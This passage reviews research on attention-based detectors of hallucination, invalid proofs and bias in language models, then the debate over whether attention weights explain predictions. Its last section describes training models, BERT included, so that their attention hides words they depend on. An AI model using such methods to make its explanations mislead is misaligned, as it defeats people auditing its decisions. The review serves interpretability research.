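The lookback ratio requires a boundary between the supplied text and the text the model generated. Two other measures do not distinguish between them. The older one is the attention score, which *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, 2024) proposed as a detector that needs no labels. It uses only each token's attention weight on itself.

Take one head's map for a text of three tokens. Each row shows how one token divides its attention.

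| | cats | chase | mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cats** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **chase** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **mice** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The mask sets the entries above the diagonal to zero, and the diagonal holds the self-weights 1, 0.1 and 0.2. The attention score is the average of their natural logarithms, (0 − 2.30 − 1.61) / 3 = −1.30. The method then averages this score over the heads of a layer. Hallucinated answers tended to get lower scores. The calculation takes very little compute, and Sriramanan and colleagues report that their detectors run up to 45 and 450 times faster than other detectors.

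Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, add the attention that each token receives. They treat the map as a graph whose nodes are tokens and whose connections are attention weights. They suspected that hallucinations come from bottlenecks in the flow of information between tokens, and mathematicians often study bottlenecks in a graph through a matrix called its Laplacian. Here it is

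L = D − A

where A is the attention map and D is a matrix with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. The diagonal entry of D for a token is the average weight it receives from itself and all later tokens. (The total a token gives out would be useless for this purpose, since it is always 1.)

In the example, "cats" receives (1 + 0.9 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.73 on average, "chase" receives (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.30, and "mice" receives 0.20. Subtracting the map gives the Laplacian:

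| | cats | chase | mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cats** | −0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| **chase** | −0.9 | 0.20 | 0 |
| **mice** | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0 |

The method, LapEigvals, uses the eigenvalues of this matrix, L. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Lv = λv, so multiplying v by L only scales it. Such a vector exists exactly when the determinant of L − λI is zero, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

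For most matrices this equation takes real work to solve. For a triangular one it is immediate. Each term of a determinant multiplies one entry from every row, using every column once. The first row has only one entry that can be nonzero, in the first column. That leaves the second row only its second entry, the third row only its third, and so on. The determinant is therefore the product of the diagonal entries:

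(−0.27 − λ)(0.20 − λ)(0 − λ) = 0

The solutions are −0.27, 0.20 and 0, which are the diagonal entries of L. By the same argument, the eigenvalues of the raw map are its self-weights, 1, 0.1 and 0.2.

Each Laplacian eigenvalue is therefore the average attention a token receives minus the attention it gives itself. "Chase" has a positive value because "mice" attends to it more than "chase" attends to itself. Two attention maps have identical eigenvalues if their tokens give themselves the same attention and receive the same average attention, even if different tokens attend to each other, so the eigenvalues cannot locate a bottleneck between two particular parts of a text.

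For each head, LapEigvals sorts the eigenvalues and keeps up to 100 of the largest. In Llama-3.1-8B, this gives up to 102,400 numbers per answer. Binkowski and colleagues compress them to 512 with principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of inputs that vary most, and train a logistic regression on those. They tested the method on six sets of questions with three models. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are typical.

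| Questions | Attention score | Raw eigenvalues | Laplacian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.493 | 0.782 | 0.830 |
| HaluEvalQA | 0.589 | 0.819 | 0.874 |
| NQ-Open | 0.556 | 0.790 | 0.827 |
| SQuADv2 | 0.538 | 0.768 | 0.791 |
| TriviaQA | 0.532 | 0.843 | 0.889 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.541 | 0.833 | 0.829 |

The original attention score is barely better than chance, but it was not trained. When Binkowski and colleagues gave a probe each head's score as a separate input, the AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.532 to 0.842. Most of the gap between the first and last columns therefore comes from training on labels and keeping the heads' scores separate. Using the Laplacian adds about 0.03 on average, which is the difference between the last two columns. This gain is fairly consistent. Across all three models, the Laplacian eigenvalues beat both the raw eigenvalues and the trained attention score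 in 14 of 18 comparisons, and on TriviaQA five Laplacian eigenvalues per head worked better than a hundred raw ones.

Another comparison in the same paper is less convincing. On TriviaQA, the Laplacian eigenvalues differed significantly between wrong and right answers in 91% of heads, compared with 80% for the attention score. But the researchers took ten eigenvalues per head from each answer and counted each as a separate example. This made the sample ten times larger, and a larger sample makes any real difference more likely to pass a significance test.

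Since the labels mark answers that conflict with a reference, this probe learned to detect false answers. CoQA questions are about a passage, so a wrong answer to one is usually also unsupported by the passage. The eigenvalues don't distinguish document tokens from answer tokens, so a user can't tell from a high violation score whether to reread the document or look for another source.

TruthfulQA is the exception in the table. Its questions are about topics on which people often hold misconceptions, such as where fortune cookies come from. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that its small size (817 questions) and uneven mix of right and wrong answers may explain the exception.

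### Uncertainty-aware heads

LapEigvals and the lookback probe both need hundreds or thousands of labelled texts. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) presents RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification), which trains no classifier.

The measure grew out of a pattern in wrong answers. When asked what King Henry is holding in the Portrait of Henry VIII, Llama-3.1-8B answered "a falcon". The reference answer is gloves and a dagger. In layer 29, most heads gave little weight to the previous token throughout the answer. Head 25 gave it a lot, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

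Vazhentsev and colleagues then compared correct and incorrect answers and found that such heads gave the preceding token more weight, on average, when the answer was correct. The difference nearly disappeared when they averaged over all heads in a layer, and it was close to zero for tokens more than two places back. They think that a model relies on the words just before the next one when it has firm grounds for choosing it, but on general patterns of what usually comes next when it hallucinates. Their experiments show a correlation and do not test this explanation directly.

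For each answer, RAUQ selects one attention head per layer, the one with the highest average weight on the preceding token. A head's weight on that token can drop substantially only if it is normally large. The rule usually picks the same heads. In 11 of the 13 middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the head it picked most often for translations was also the one it picked most often for answers about a passage. Using 100 validation examples per task to choose one head per layer worked no better.

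The score then combines the attention weight with the model's own token probabilities. Let pᵢ be the probability the model gave to the i-th token of the answer, and aᵢ the chosen head's weight from that token to the one before. The confidence in the first token is p₁. For every later token it is

cᵢ = α pᵢ + (1 − α) aᵢ cᵢ₋₁

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Because cᵢ₋₁ appears in the formula, doubt about one token carries over to the next. The model may be sure of a word only because it follows from an earlier mistake. The layer's uncertainty is the average of −log cᵢ over the answer, and the final score is the highest value among the middle layers.

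For example, take α = 0.2 and an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. If the second token gives the first a weight of 0.6, then

c₂ = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.59

If the third token's attention weight on the second is 0.5, c₃ is 0.42 and the layer's uncertainty is 0.50. If that weight drops to 0.1, c₃ falls to 0.23 and the uncertainty rises to 0.70. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so a score based on them alone would not change.

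With α = 1, RAUQ gives the same ranking as perplexity, so perplexity is the natural baseline for measuring what attention adds. Vazhentsev and colleagues report the following AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and averages over four models with 7 to 10 billion parameters.

| Score | Question answering | Summaries | Translation | Average, four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | 0.724 | 0.815 | 0.713 | 0.716 |
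| Perplexity | 0.701 | 0.812 | 0.690 | 0.710 |
| Attention score | 0.497 | 0.552 | 0.553 | 0.538 |

Attention adds about 0.02 for answers and translations by Llama, and almost nothing for summaries. Averaged over the four models, the gain is only 0.006. RAUQ's advantage looks larger on the paper's main measure, the prediction rejection ratio. This ratio measures how much the remaining answers improve when a system withholds the most uncertain ones, and it is 0 for random rejection and 1 for perfect rejection. For Llama-3.1-8B, RAUQ scores 0.413 and perplexity 0.370. RAUQ adds about 0.01 seconds to an answer that takes 1.16 seconds, while methods that draw several answers and compare them take at least five times as long.

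The size of the preceding token's weight seems to matter more than a sudden drop in it. When Vazhentsev and colleagues subtracted the head's running average from each weight, leaving only the change, the rejection ratio fell from 0.413 to 0.361. The method also doesn't depend on attention weights in particular. Replacing them with scores computed from the model's gradients, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output, lowered the ratio by only 0.004 on the seven datasets they tried.

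The claim that RAUQ needs no labels also needs qualifying, because Vazhentsev and colleagues chose α = 0.2 on a small set of examples before using it for every untuned model. For chat models, which have had further training to follow instructions, they replaced the token probability with a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are and set α to 0.9, which gives the attention term a weight of only 0.1. For the two chat models they tested, RAUQ's average rejection ratio was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for the spread of the predictions alone.

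RAUQ measures uncertainty, so it can detect either kind of factual error if the model was unsure when it made the error. In the summary tests, an error was a statement that the document did not support, and in question answering it was an answer that conflicted with the reference. A model may be quite certain when it repeats a mistake from a document or a falsehood from its training text, and RAUQ would then miss the error. Vazhentsev and colleagues examined wrong answers with low uncertainty on TruthfulQA and found that most were common misconceptions. With another model, Qwen-2.5-7B, RAUQ's rejection ratio on TruthfulQA was −0.02, no better than withholding answers at random.

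### Results from 2026

The 2026 paper on attention sinks, which shares a first author with LapEigvals, presents a simpler measure that usually beats it. This measure, SinkProbe, drops the second half of the Laplacian eigenvalue and keeps only the average attention each token receives. In the three-token example, its values are 0.73, 0.30 and 0.20.

The difference matters most for the first token. It can attend only to itself, so its self-weight is always 1 and its Laplacian eigenvalue is never above zero. LapEigvals keeps the largest eigenvalues, so it tends to discard this token, which is usually the strongest sink, while SinkProbe keeps it. Binkowski and colleagues report that the first token already carries a strong signal, and that adding a few more sinks, many of them in the answer, improves detection.

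They also reran the older measures under the same conditions, on seven datasets and four models. These are the AUROCs for the largest model, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters). GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the last column averages all seven datasets.

| Measure | TriviaQA | SQuADv2 | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention score, no training | 0.659 | 0.641 | 0.678 | 0.712 | 0.688 |
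| Raw eigenvalues | 0.815 | 0.745 | 0.779 | 0.780 | 0.781 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.860 | 0.777 | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.813 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.866 | 0.783 | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.826 |
| SinkProbe | 0.878 | 0.790 | 0.821 | 0.811 | 0.830 |

SinkProbe came first in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, but often by only about 0.01, which is within the variation between repeated tests. The lookback ratio, the oldest of the trained measures, still performs well. It beat the Laplacian eigenvalues (LapEigvals) in 17 combinations, tied in one and lost in ten. The 2025 paper had called LapEigvals the best attention-based method without including the lookback ratio in its main comparison.

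The lookback ratio's score of 0.866 on TriviaQA is also surprising because those questions come without a document. The "context" is just the prompt, so the ratio can't be detecting neglect of a source text. Binkowski and colleagues suggest that when tokens in the answer become sinks, later tokens attend more to the answer and less to the prompt, which lowers the ratio. If so, the lookback ratio and SinkProbe partly measure the same thing, which would help explain why their results are so close.

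Results for the attention score depend heavily on the set-up. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, nominally the same score has an AUROC of 0.532 in the 2025 paper and 0.678 in the 2026 paper. Results are sensitive to whether the score includes the prompt, whose tokens may far outnumber those of the answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that leaving out the prompt tokens raised the score's average rejection ratio from 0.069 to 0.101, and that choosing one head per layer by their rule raised it to 0.144.

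Other recent methods track how attention changes during computation. *HalluZig* (2026) tracks how the graph of attention weights changes from one layer to the next, on the grounds that earlier measures discard this structure. *Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* tracks how widely attention spreads as a model works through mathematics problems, and reports AUROC gains of up to 0.076 over scores based on the model's output.

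Trained probes perform better when labelled examples from the same task are available. Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with a lookback probe on ten datasets using Llama-3.1-8B. When the probe was trained on the dataset it was tested on, its average rejection ratio was 0.495, against 0.432 for RAUQ. When it was trained on the other nine, its ratio fell to 0.166, while RAUQ, which needs no training, stayed at 0.432. RAUQ is therefore the safer choice for a new kind of task without labelled examples, even though most of its signal comes from the token probabilities.

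## Attention measures of faulty reasoning and of bias

An argument can be faulty even when every statement in it is true. "Some mammals live in the sea, and whales live in the sea, so whales are mammals" contains three true statements, but the third does not follow from the other two. A text can also be biased without stating anything false, for example by mentioning a suspect's nationality only when the suspect is foreign. A-Trust scores both logic and bias. Researchers who study only one of these faults have tried other measures, several of which use more than attention weights.

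### Proofs as graphs

In *Geometry of Reason*, Noël (2026) tested whether a model's internal values can separate valid mathematical proofs from invalid ones. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Noël fed each finished proof to a reader model and, as in LapEigvals, treated attention as a graph over the tokens.

Unlike LapEigvals, Noël's method first removes the direction of the connections. It averages each attention map A with its transpose, the same table with rows and columns swapped:

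W = ½(A + Aᵀ)

It then averages W over all heads in the layer. In the "cats chase mice" example from the previous section, "chase" gives "cats" a weight of 0.9 and "cats" gives "chase" nothing, so the connection between them is 0.45. The connection between "cats" and "mice" is 0.15, and the one between "chase" and "mice" is 0.25. The Laplacian is L = D − W, where the diagonal matrix D holds the sum of each row of W. For this one head it is

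| | cats | chase | mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **cats** | 0.60 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| **chase** | −0.45 | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| **mice** | −0.15 | −0.25 | 0.40 |

This matrix is not triangular, so its eigenvalues are no longer the diagonal entries. They are 0, 0.59 and 1.11, and they depend on which tokens connect to which. The smallest is always 0 because each row sums to zero.

The second-smallest eigenvalue, called the Fiedler value, measures how strongly the graph is connected. It is the lowest possible total of Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all pairs of tokens, where each token i has a number xᵢ, the numbers sum to 0 and their squares sum to 1. If only weak connections link two parts of the text, the total is low, because the tokens within each part can share a number and only the weak connections then add to the total. If "mice" had connections of only 0.05 to each of the other tokens, the Fiedler value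 would fall from 0.59 to 0.15.

The high-frequency energy ratio, or HFER, adds the hidden states. One entry of the hidden state gives one number per token, which engineers call a signal on the graph. The eigenvectors of L split this signal into patterns. Patterns with small eigenvalues change little between strongly connected tokens, while those with large eigenvalues change sharply. HFER is the share of the signal's energy, meaning its sum of squares, in the half of the patterns with the largest eigenvalues:

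HFER = (energy in the upper half of the patterns) / (energy in all patterns)

If two connected tokens have values of 3 and 1, the smooth pattern is their average, 2 and 2, and the sharp pattern is the remainder, 1 and −1. The energies of these patterns are 8 and 2, so HFER is 2/10 = 0.2. Values of 3 and 3 would give 0, and values of 3 and −3 would give 1. The actual calculation adds up the energy over all entries of the hidden states.

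Noël expected a model to combine information smoothly across connected tokens when it processes valid reasoning, which would mean a low HFER and a high Fiedler value. When Noël used the data to select the best measure, HFER was selected most often for six of the seven reader models and smoothness for the other. The Fiedler value depends only on attention weights, but HFER and smoothness also use hidden states, so the main results do not show how well attention weights would do by themselves.

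### How much of the signal is logic

Noël used seven reader models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and 454 proofs from MiniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, HFER averaged 0.170 for valid proofs and 0.333 for invalid ones, a difference of three times the typical spread within a group (d = 3.0). The accuracy depends on how Noël chose the measure, the layer and the threshold.

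| Evaluation | Accuracy across the models |
|---|---|
| Choice made on all the proofs | 85.9–95.6% |
| Nested cross-validation | 82.8–85.9% |
| One held-out test set | 73.6–83.5% |
| Always answering "invalid" | about 57% |

In each round, nested cross-validation makes these choices again without using the proofs it will test them on. Noël attributes the gap between the top two rows to the need to calibrate, and argues that a user with about 50 labelled proofs could expect the higher figures. But nested cross-validation also calibrates on several hundred labelled proofs from the same collection, so its figures are the better guide to new proofs of the same kind.

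A larger problem is that people wrote the 154 proofs originally labelled valid, and language models wrote the 300 labelled invalid. Noël later relabelled 33 to 51 of the model-written proofs as valid, depending on the reader model. On the corrected labels, a rule that called every human proof valid and every model proof invalid would still be right 89% to 93% of the time. The accuracy figures therefore cannot rule out that the method mainly detects whether a person or a model wrote the proof.

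In one of two controls, Noël compared 16 correct proofs written by models with 16 incorrect ones. Lean had rejected all 32. The Fiedler value in the last layer differed between the groups (d = 1.30), but no other measure differed reliably, and Noël calls the result suggestive. The selection of proofs also made a difference more likely, because Noël found the correct ones by inspecting cases that the spectral method had classified as valid.

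For the other control, Noël made 40 flawed variants of valid human proofs by deleting steps or substituting incorrect lemmas (auxiliary results that a proof relies on). In the last layer of Llama-3.2-1B, average HFER rose from 0.331 to 0.378 (d = 1.10), and all eight combinations of measure and layer changed in the expected direction. This is good evidence that the measures do not reflect authorship alone. But the invalid proofs in the full collection average 0.450 in the same layer, so the introduced errors account for only about 40% of the original gap. The rest may reflect authorship, or the model-written proofs may contain worse errors.

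If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a single threshold classifies about 93% of cases correctly at d = 3.0 and 71% at the smaller effect of d = 1.1. Deleting a step or inserting a wrong lemma also makes a proof read oddly, so a stronger control would include edits that look equally odd but leave the proof valid.

A test on proof search avoids the authorship problem more fully. Llama-3.1-8B generated 16 attempts at each problem, and Noël used different scores to choose one. Choosing by HFER gave a correct proof for 34.2% of problems, compared with 29.8% for the probability the model gave the text and 22.4% for a random choice. Combining HFER with the probability raised the figure to 37.1%. Since the same model generated all the candidates, HFER must have detected something other than human authorship. Yet the text's probability had the higher AUROC, 0.979 against 0.962 for HFER.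 Noël suggests that HFER is better for choosing proofs because it penalises attempts that are fluent but incoherent.

The results for short proofs fit this interpretation less well. A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, and 107 of the proofs have only one. A single tactic such as `norm_num`, which tells Lean to evaluate numerical expressions, contains no chain of reasoning that could break, so the signal should be weak for these proofs if the method measured the coherence of an argument. But d is 6.69 for them, and it falls steadily to 1.31 for proofs with seven or more tactics.

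Text length could also influence the scores. In *Self-Attention as Transport*, Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026) found a correlation of 0.78 between text length and a second eigenvalue of this type in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Dividing by the square root of the length overcorrected, changing the correlation to −0.61. In one of their hallucination datasets, length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.96. Noël checked for this by sorting the proofs into five groups by length, and accuracy stayed between 87% and 100%. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the accuracy, though authorship could produce high accuracy within each group.

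Dahlem and colleagues also prove that a family of spectral measures gives the same result for an attention map and its transpose. Their proof covers LapEigvals, and the Fiedler value has the same limit because W is identical for a map and its transpose. These measures therefore ignore the direction of attention, although an argument has a direction, from premises to conclusion. This matters less in models with a causal mask, where every connection runs from a later token to an earlier one.

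The smoothness results need more caution. Noël defines smoothness as 1 minus the ratio of the signal's variation across connections to its largest possible variation, so it must lie between 0 and 1. The reported averages range from −0.144 to 1.012, so the program must have calculated something else. Noël also writes that valid proofs are smoother in all models, but they are less smooth in most of the layers listed for Llama-3.1-8B. HFER does not have this inconsistency, since it is lower for valid proofs in every model.

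None of these experiments shows that particular attention heads produce the signal. One version of the paper says that ablation studies, which remove parts of a model, trace the signal to induction heads, but the results include no experiment that removes heads. The other version's limitations section calls the method a diagnostic based on correlation. Accuracy also drops to about 50% when a threshold from one model is used on another.

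The method works less well on ordinary mathematical writing than on Lean proofs. Noël tested Llama-3.2-1B on 227 informal solutions to problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and d fell to 0.78. The spectral threshold classified 77.1% of the solutions correctly, only one solution more than always giving the more common label (76.6%). With equal numbers of valid and invalid solutions, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Noël therefore limits the claims to formal Lean proofs.

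### A wrong answer and a broken argument

*Attention Dispersion as a Diagnostic Signal for Hallucination in Large Language Models* uses only attention weights and tests ordinary written solutions. At each step, it calculates the entropy of every head's weights, −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ, where aᵢ is the weight on token i. Entropy is high when attention spreads widely. In the "dogs bark because they" example, the entropy for "they" is 1.05, compared with 1.39 for an even spread over four tokens. The method averages entropy over the heads in each layer, and the dispersion is the standard deviation of these averages across layers. If four layers had average entropies of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the dispersion would be 0.22.

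More and Pawar believe that attention stays stable through the layers when reasoning is sound and becomes erratic when it fails. The standard deviation is a poor measure of this because it ignores the order of the layers. Entropies of 1.0, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.4 rise and fall from layer to layer, but their standard deviation is 0.22, the same as if they rose steadily from 1.0 to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6. The formula also compares layers at a single step, although More and Pawar call the quantity temporal.

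Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters attempted the problems. A logistic regression was trained to predict whether the final answer was wrong from the average dispersion, the average and maximum entropy, and a measure of attention confidence. MATH-500 is a subset of MATH.

| Problems | Model size | Attention features | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 0.699 | 0.690 |
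| MATH-500 | 1.5 billion | 0.675 | 0.626 |
| MATH-500 | 3 billion | 0.658 | 0.582 |

These AUROCs are modest. Attention's advantage over output probabilities is largest for the bigger model, but only because the score based on output probabilities declines more than the attention score does. The classifier gave considerable weight to average and maximum entropy, so the results cannot be attributed to dispersion alone. Maximum entropy may partly measure length, since entropy can reach 4.6 when a head can attend to 100 tokens and 6.9 when it can attend to 1,000. Long solutions may fail more often because the problems are harder, and the study does not compare its features with length.

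A wrong final answer is also an imperfect label for faulty logic. Suppose Ann buys 3 packs of 8 pens and gives away 4. A model that misreads 4 as 14 may write "3 × 8 = 24 and 24 − 14 = 10, so she has 10 left". The answer is wrong, but every step follows from the misread number. Another model may write "3 × 8 = 26 and 26 − 4 = 20, so she has 20 left". The answer is right only because two errors cancel out. A probe trained on final-answer labels learns to flag the first solution, even though its logic is valid, and to pass the second despite its errors.

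Lean's verdict is closer to logical validity because it depends on the steps of the proof. But Lean can also reject a proof that doesn't contradict itself, because the proof names a lemma that does not exist. Noël also used a Qwen model that processes each token with only some of its parts to compare types of error. The effect was nearly the same for logical errors (d = 0.56) as for calculation errors (d = 0.53), so HFER and related measures may detect mathematical errors in general rather than just faulty logic.

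### A model's own bias and bias in a text

A trust score for texts must detect bias in what the model reads, but research on "bias heads" has concentrated on the model's own tendency to favour stereotypes when it writes. A head that helps a model choose "men" when asked who is more trustworthy need not respond to a newspaper article that makes the same claim. A model could also recognise the article's bias without favouring the same stereotype in its own writing.

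Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Bias A-head?*, used gradients to assign bias scores to individual attention heads. They attached a multiplier to each head's output and calculated how quickly a measure of stereotyping changed with the multiplier, so heads with a larger effect got larger scores. According to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), which searches for biased heads in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2, Yang and colleagues found that a small group of heads contributed disproportionately to stereotyped associations, and that switching them off reduced measured bias with little loss of performance.

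*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) gives reasons to doubt such findings, at least for a newer method called DiffHeads. This method prompts a model to play a role and choose between social groups, for example by saying whether men or women are more trustworthy. It labels an answer unfair if the model chooses a group and fair if it declines. It then searches for heads that score highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones.

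The score measures how strongly a head's output points in a reference direction derived from the answer. That output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights, so even a successful result would not show that attention weights alone reveal bias.

Alam repeated the procedure on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. At first the scores seemed to track the length of the answers instead of their fairness. In Qwen, the ranking of heads by their response to length was nearly the reverse of their ranking by unfairness, with a correlation of −0.95. This explanation was plausible because declining to choose a group takes many more words than choosing one.

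Alam's experiment refuted the idea that answer length accounted for the link between the scores and fairness. Alam asked the same 60 questions with instructions to answer either briefly or at length, which separated the effect of length from that of fairness. Among the brief answers, length explained only 1% of the variation in the scores, while the fairness label still correlated strongly with them. Across all answers, the wording of the prompt explained 64% of the variation.

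The correlation with the label does not show that the heads respond to bias either. An answer can count as unfair only if it names the chosen group, and most brief refusals named none. In 59 of the 60 brief answers, the fairness label matched whether the answer mentioned a group. The score would look the same if the heads were responding to the word "women". Alam argues that comparing pairs of sentences that differ only in the group word creates a similar ambiguity.

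Switching off the ten selected heads did not reduce bias in any valid test. The description of DiffHeads does not specify one step of the calculation, so Alam tried two versions on each model, using 80 new questions. The percentages exclude answers that fit neither label.

| Model and version | Unfair answers before | Unfair answers after | Answers that fit neither label, after |
|---|---|---|---|
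| Qwen, version A | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 of 80 |
| Qwen, version B | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 of 80 |
| Llama, version A | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 of 80 |
| Llama, version B | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 of 80 |

Llama appeared to improve because it had stopped answering properly. If Alam had counted the 25 unclassifiable answers as fair, the rate would have looked even better, at 40%. Earlier researchers had also noticed that a model can seem less biased when it produces nonsense, because nonsense expresses few stereotypes.

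The experiment could detect real effects. When Alam instead switched off heads that scored highly on fair answers, 8 refusals in Qwen and 13 in Llama turned into choices, and no choice turned into a refusal. But switching off version B of the supposed bias heads also turned 8 refusals into choices in Qwen, so both groups of heads may simply help the model decline to answer. The prompt mattered far more than the heads. In a separate test on Qwen, removing the role instructions reduced unfair answers from 96.7% to 18.0%.

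Alam's results show that a score can closely follow a bias label while the attention heads respond to something that only accompanies the label. However, Alam tested only two models and used far fewer questions than the 2,516 in the original work. The results do not show that bias has no location in a model, and they do not directly test the gradient method of Yang and colleagues, who checked their attention heads with a second measure of bias.

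The same difficulty applies when a probe scores a finished text. A-Trust's bias probe learned to separate stereotyped sentences from texts that were often about arithmetic or computer code, so it could do well by detecting mentions of social groups. A more demanding test would pair each stereotyped sentence with a fair one about the same group and check whether the probe still ranks the stereotyped one higher.

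## The case that attention weights do not show a model's reasons

Even a bias probe that passed such a test would show only that attention differs between biased and fair text, not that the attention made the model write either one. Causal claims of this kind were common by 2019. Many papers printed heatmaps, in which darker shading marks words with larger attention weights, and presented the dark words as the reason for a model's prediction. Several research groups then tested whether attention weights do show the reasons for a prediction. They worked mostly with small text classifiers, which decide, for example, whether a film review is positive or negative. Most of these classifiers have a single set of attention weights per text, whereas a current language model has hundreds of attention heads, each with its own weights.

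### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction.

Jain and Wallace's main model was a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. Each word's hidden state can therefore contain information from the whole text. An attention layer weights the hidden states and adds them up, and a final layer turns the sum into a prediction. For comparison, they trained simpler models in which a word's hidden state depends on that word alone.

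They compared the attention weights with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how fast the prediction changes when the word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. The table reports agreement as Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.40 means that the measures agree on 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. Where the table gives a range, it covers the two classes in a task.

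| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Simple model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

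Attention agrees modestly with gradients in the BiLSTMs and much better in the simple models. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is lower in the BiLSTMs because a BiLSTM mixes words before the attention layer weights them. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) also found only modest agreement between a BiLSTM's attention and its gradients.

The gradient and leave-one-out measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by more than 0.2 on average. Noise could partly explain the low values of τ, since most words in a text are unimportant and their ranking means little, but it should also have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out measures.

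Jain and Wallace altered a model's attention weights and left the rest of the model alone to see whether the prediction would change. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste", and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Another set of weights emphasised "was" and produced the same probability. Shuffling the weights at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

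The arithmetic of a small classifier makes this easy. Let zₜ be the score that the final layer would give to word t's hidden state by itself, and αₜ the word's weight. The prediction depends only on the sum

z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₙzₙ

Suppose the BiLSTM has spread the negative tone so widely that "waste" and "was" both score −4.6. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two words then give z = −4.6, and so do weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Either way, the probability of a positive review is 1 / (1 + e^4.6), or 0.01.

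Jain and Wallace also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the model's own while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of the original. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the search found weights near that maximum. The main exception was hospital notes that the model had classified as showing diabetes, where a few words are decisive and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

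### Removing the most heavily weighted items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights rank the hidden states entering the attention layer by their effect on the decision, regardless of how those states relate to the original words. They set the largest weight to zero, scaled up the others (for example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 became 0, 0.6 and 0.4), and checked whether the classifier changed its decision.

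In a model that sorts Yahoo Answers questions into ten topics, removing the most heavily weighted sentence changed 9.2% of decisions, while removing a random sentence changed 1.8%. The most heavily weighted sentence was therefore more important than average. But in about 90% of cases neither removal changed the decision, even though the model usually had ten or fewer sentences to weigh. Repetition probably explains part of this, since a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences.

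Serrano and Smith then removed items one after another until the model's decision changed. If attention weights ranked importance well, removing items in order of weight should have changed the decision after few removals. Removing them in order of gradient often took fewer. In all 16 models that mix information between words or sentences before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the weight order did. In models without such mixing, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention weights are a noisy predictor of importance and should not be used to justify a decision.

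### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, object, as a defender of heatmaps could, that a model never produces the weights Jain and Wallace found by searching, so no heatmap would display them. They instead trained models whose own weights mislead.

For each task, they chose words that the model needs but should appear to ignore, and added a penalty to the training objective:

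penalty = −λ log(1 − s)

Here s is the share of attention on the chosen words, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.16 for a share of 80% and 0.001 for a share of 1%, so training pushes attention away from these words. Pruthi and colleagues used two kinds of small classifier and BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. In BERT, they stopped the chosen words and the other words from exchanging information, and penalised the attention of the one token that could attend to both groups. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with the share of attention on the chosen words in brackets.

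| Task | Chosen words | Trained without them | Ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon | "she", "Mr." and similar | 95.0% | 97.2% (13.9%) | 97.2% (0.01%) |
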